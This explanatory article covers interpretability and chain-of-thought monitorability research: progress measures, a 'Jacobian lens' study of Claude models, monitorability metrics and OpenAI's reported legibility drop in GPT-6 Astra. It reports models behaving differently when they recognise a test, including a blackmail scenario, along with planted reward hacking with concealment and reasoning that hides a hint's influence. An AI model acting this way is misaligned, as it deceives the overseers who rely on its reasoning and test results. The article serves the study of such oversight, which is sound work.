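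Once Nanda and colleagues knew the model's method, they could check how far earlier checkpoints had developed it. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the parts of the model's output at the five frequencies and measured how well these predicted the answers. The "excluded loss" is the loss on the training sums with just those parts removed. Removing them does little harm while the model relies on memory, but the excluded loss rises once it relies on rotations.

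| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Ordinary test scores did not improve for 8,000 passes while the new method developed. They jumped only when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, removed the memorised answers.

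This is a progress measure, a quantity inside a model that changes smoothly before the model's behaviour changes. But the team had to finish training the model and analyse it by hand before they knew which frequencies to watch, and a developer worried about a new ability has no finished model to analyse. The team also acknowledge that their measures could not predict when the jump would come.

Later work on language models has the same weakness, as does patching attention patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models trained to fill in missing words. Attention patterns that follow grammar appeared in these models before their scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. But nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers already knew what they were looking for when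 they searched the old checkpoints. A more general measure, the local learning coefficient, estimates how much room a model's current parameters have to vary while its loss stays similarly low. It changes at known turning points in training, but nobody has yet used it to predict one.

Researchers have made more progress with fine-tuning. They can find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and track whether the model moves along it during training. They can also flag training examples beforehand that are likely to strengthen the trait. But Barez and colleagues found no published system that can, at scale, monitor a training run, intervene when a measure leaves its agreed range, and test again.

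### Reading words that the model has not written

To study a finished model, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as the length of a sentence. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

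Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did both with Anthropic's Claude models. Their "Jacobian lens" finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. For each layer they calculate

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

where *h* is the model's internal state at that layer and *h*_final is its state at the last layer. The derivative measures how a small nudge to *h* changes the final state, at the same place in the text and at later ones. The average, taken over 1,000 prompts, keeps the nudge's general effect and discards what it happened to do in one text. The team multiplies a state by *J*, then applies the model's usual step for scoring words. This produces a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to say.

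Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that "spider" appeared in the lens when a model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. A table of stored replies, like the one Block imagined, would have no intermediate step to replace. The swap is therefore evidence that the model worked out this answer in two steps, which the answer 8 alone could not show. Whether working in steps amounts to intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined.

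The researchers also removed the strongest of these directions throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. A developer relying on multiple-choice benchmarks would hardly have noticed this loss.

### Taking away the suspicion of a test

The team used the lens on the fictional-email test in which Claude Opus 4 had threatened blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was processing the early part of the prompt, before it had written anything.

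Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7 per cent.

Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still declined in the large majority of runs. The 7 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use, and removing words like "scenario" and "experiment" may also disturb other reasoning. But a developer deciding how much autonomy to give the model should not rely on the zero rate either.

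The lens also detected faults that researchers had planted. In one model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" ranked high at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, while a comparison model showed almost none. These words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They could be a useful early warning, or they could reflect only the model's recent training on those documents.

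Even a clear readout needs interpretation. The word "fake" appeared when one model recognised a staged scenario, when another spotted fabricated search results, and when a third was about to invent a software bug. Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, although Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of them on an open-weight model.

### When a probe finds nothing

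A negative result from a probe does not prove that the thing it looks for is absent. In the lens study, researchers had trained a model to exploit biases in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, such as simple multiplication. The logit lens, an older method that reads the middle layers as if they were the last one, showed neither word at the same places in the text. Someone with only the logit lens could have concluded that the model had no such aim, and a better tool may one day show what the Jacobian lens misses.

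The lens has some known blind spots. It finds only concepts that the model can name with a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can also miss skills that have become automatic. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues accept that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. Mahran's theorems about answers are also one-sided, since passing a test never rules out further ability.

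### How much the written reasoning reveals

The chain of thought is much easier to read than activations, but it is text the model produces and may leave out what mattered. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can work out from such text what a system did and why. Guan and colleagues propose three kinds of test for it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

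| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a task with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Set a task where they can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats | Whether the result has that property |

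The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. The simplest form multiplies the two, so a monitor that always raises the alarm scores zero.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60 per cent of the time with the hint and 20 per cent without it. The hint then accounts for at least two-thirds of the hinted answers (40 of every 60). A monitor that flags half the hinted answers gets a catch rate of 0.5/0.667, or 0.75. If it also leaves unflagged 90 per cent of the cases it should not flag, it scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

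Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A weak monitor did better with more computation, and better still when it could read the model's reasoning. It also helped to ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

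*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing it down. Many researchers had hoped that a model would have to reveal its reasoning on such tasks.

### Astra's shorter reasoning

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a reversal for a company whose researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

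OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when the company compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, a hint or other change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a separate, plausible justification. Monitors shown everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. Monitors shown only actions did better with Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint.

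Lower monitorability also makes other evidence harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors catch 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 60 per cent of Astra's. If Sol misbehaves 100 times, it receives 80 flags and 20 cases are missed. Astra's 40 flags would then correspond to about 67 cases, 27 of them missed, so Astra would misbehave less often than Sol but have more undetected cases.

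### Choosing a design for its legibility

Developers can measure monitorability, so they can treat it as a design goal alongside performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracks it step by step through reinforcement learning, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures it in looped models. These models have an unusual architecture that passes activations through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing each token.

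Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Astra is such a model. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because if other companies went further, models might eventually reason in ways that people could not read at all. Looping might be one reason Astra writes less, but OpenAI's comparison with Sol does not isolate the effect of looping.

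How a developer compares two designs affects the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares models at similar output lengths, because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. This helps show why one design is less legible than another. But users choose a level of effort rather than an output length, and at medium effort Astra wrote much less than Sol, which made its disadvantage especially large. A developer choosing what to release should compare designs at the settings people will use.

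Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Giving up a more efficient architecture to keep a model legible would also mean higher costs or a weaker model.

The first reason to preserve written reasoning, even when that requires trade-offs, is that it has no substitute. Lenses and probes have known blind spots, and monitors that see only actions miss more. Written reasoning also helps developers find faults during training, when they can still fix them. Architecture deserves particular care because developers can ask a finished model to reason for longer but cannot easily replace its design.

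However, users pay the cost every time they run the model, while the benefit is uncertain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legible reasoning, which a person can follow, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model really reached its answer. A developer could pay for legible reasoning that isn't faithful. Training the model to improve its monitorability score might simply teach it to write reasoning that satisfies monitors. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also predicts that this protection will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. Finally, a company that pays the cost alone may lose customers to its rivals.

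The tradeoff seems easier to justify for agents that work unsupervised with access to important systems, where one missed case can do great harm. It would bring very little benefit for a model that only translates menus. Competition is more a reason to adopt a shared rule than to give up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Like any capability threshold, that limit will constrain the company more if it publishes a number before the next model is ready.
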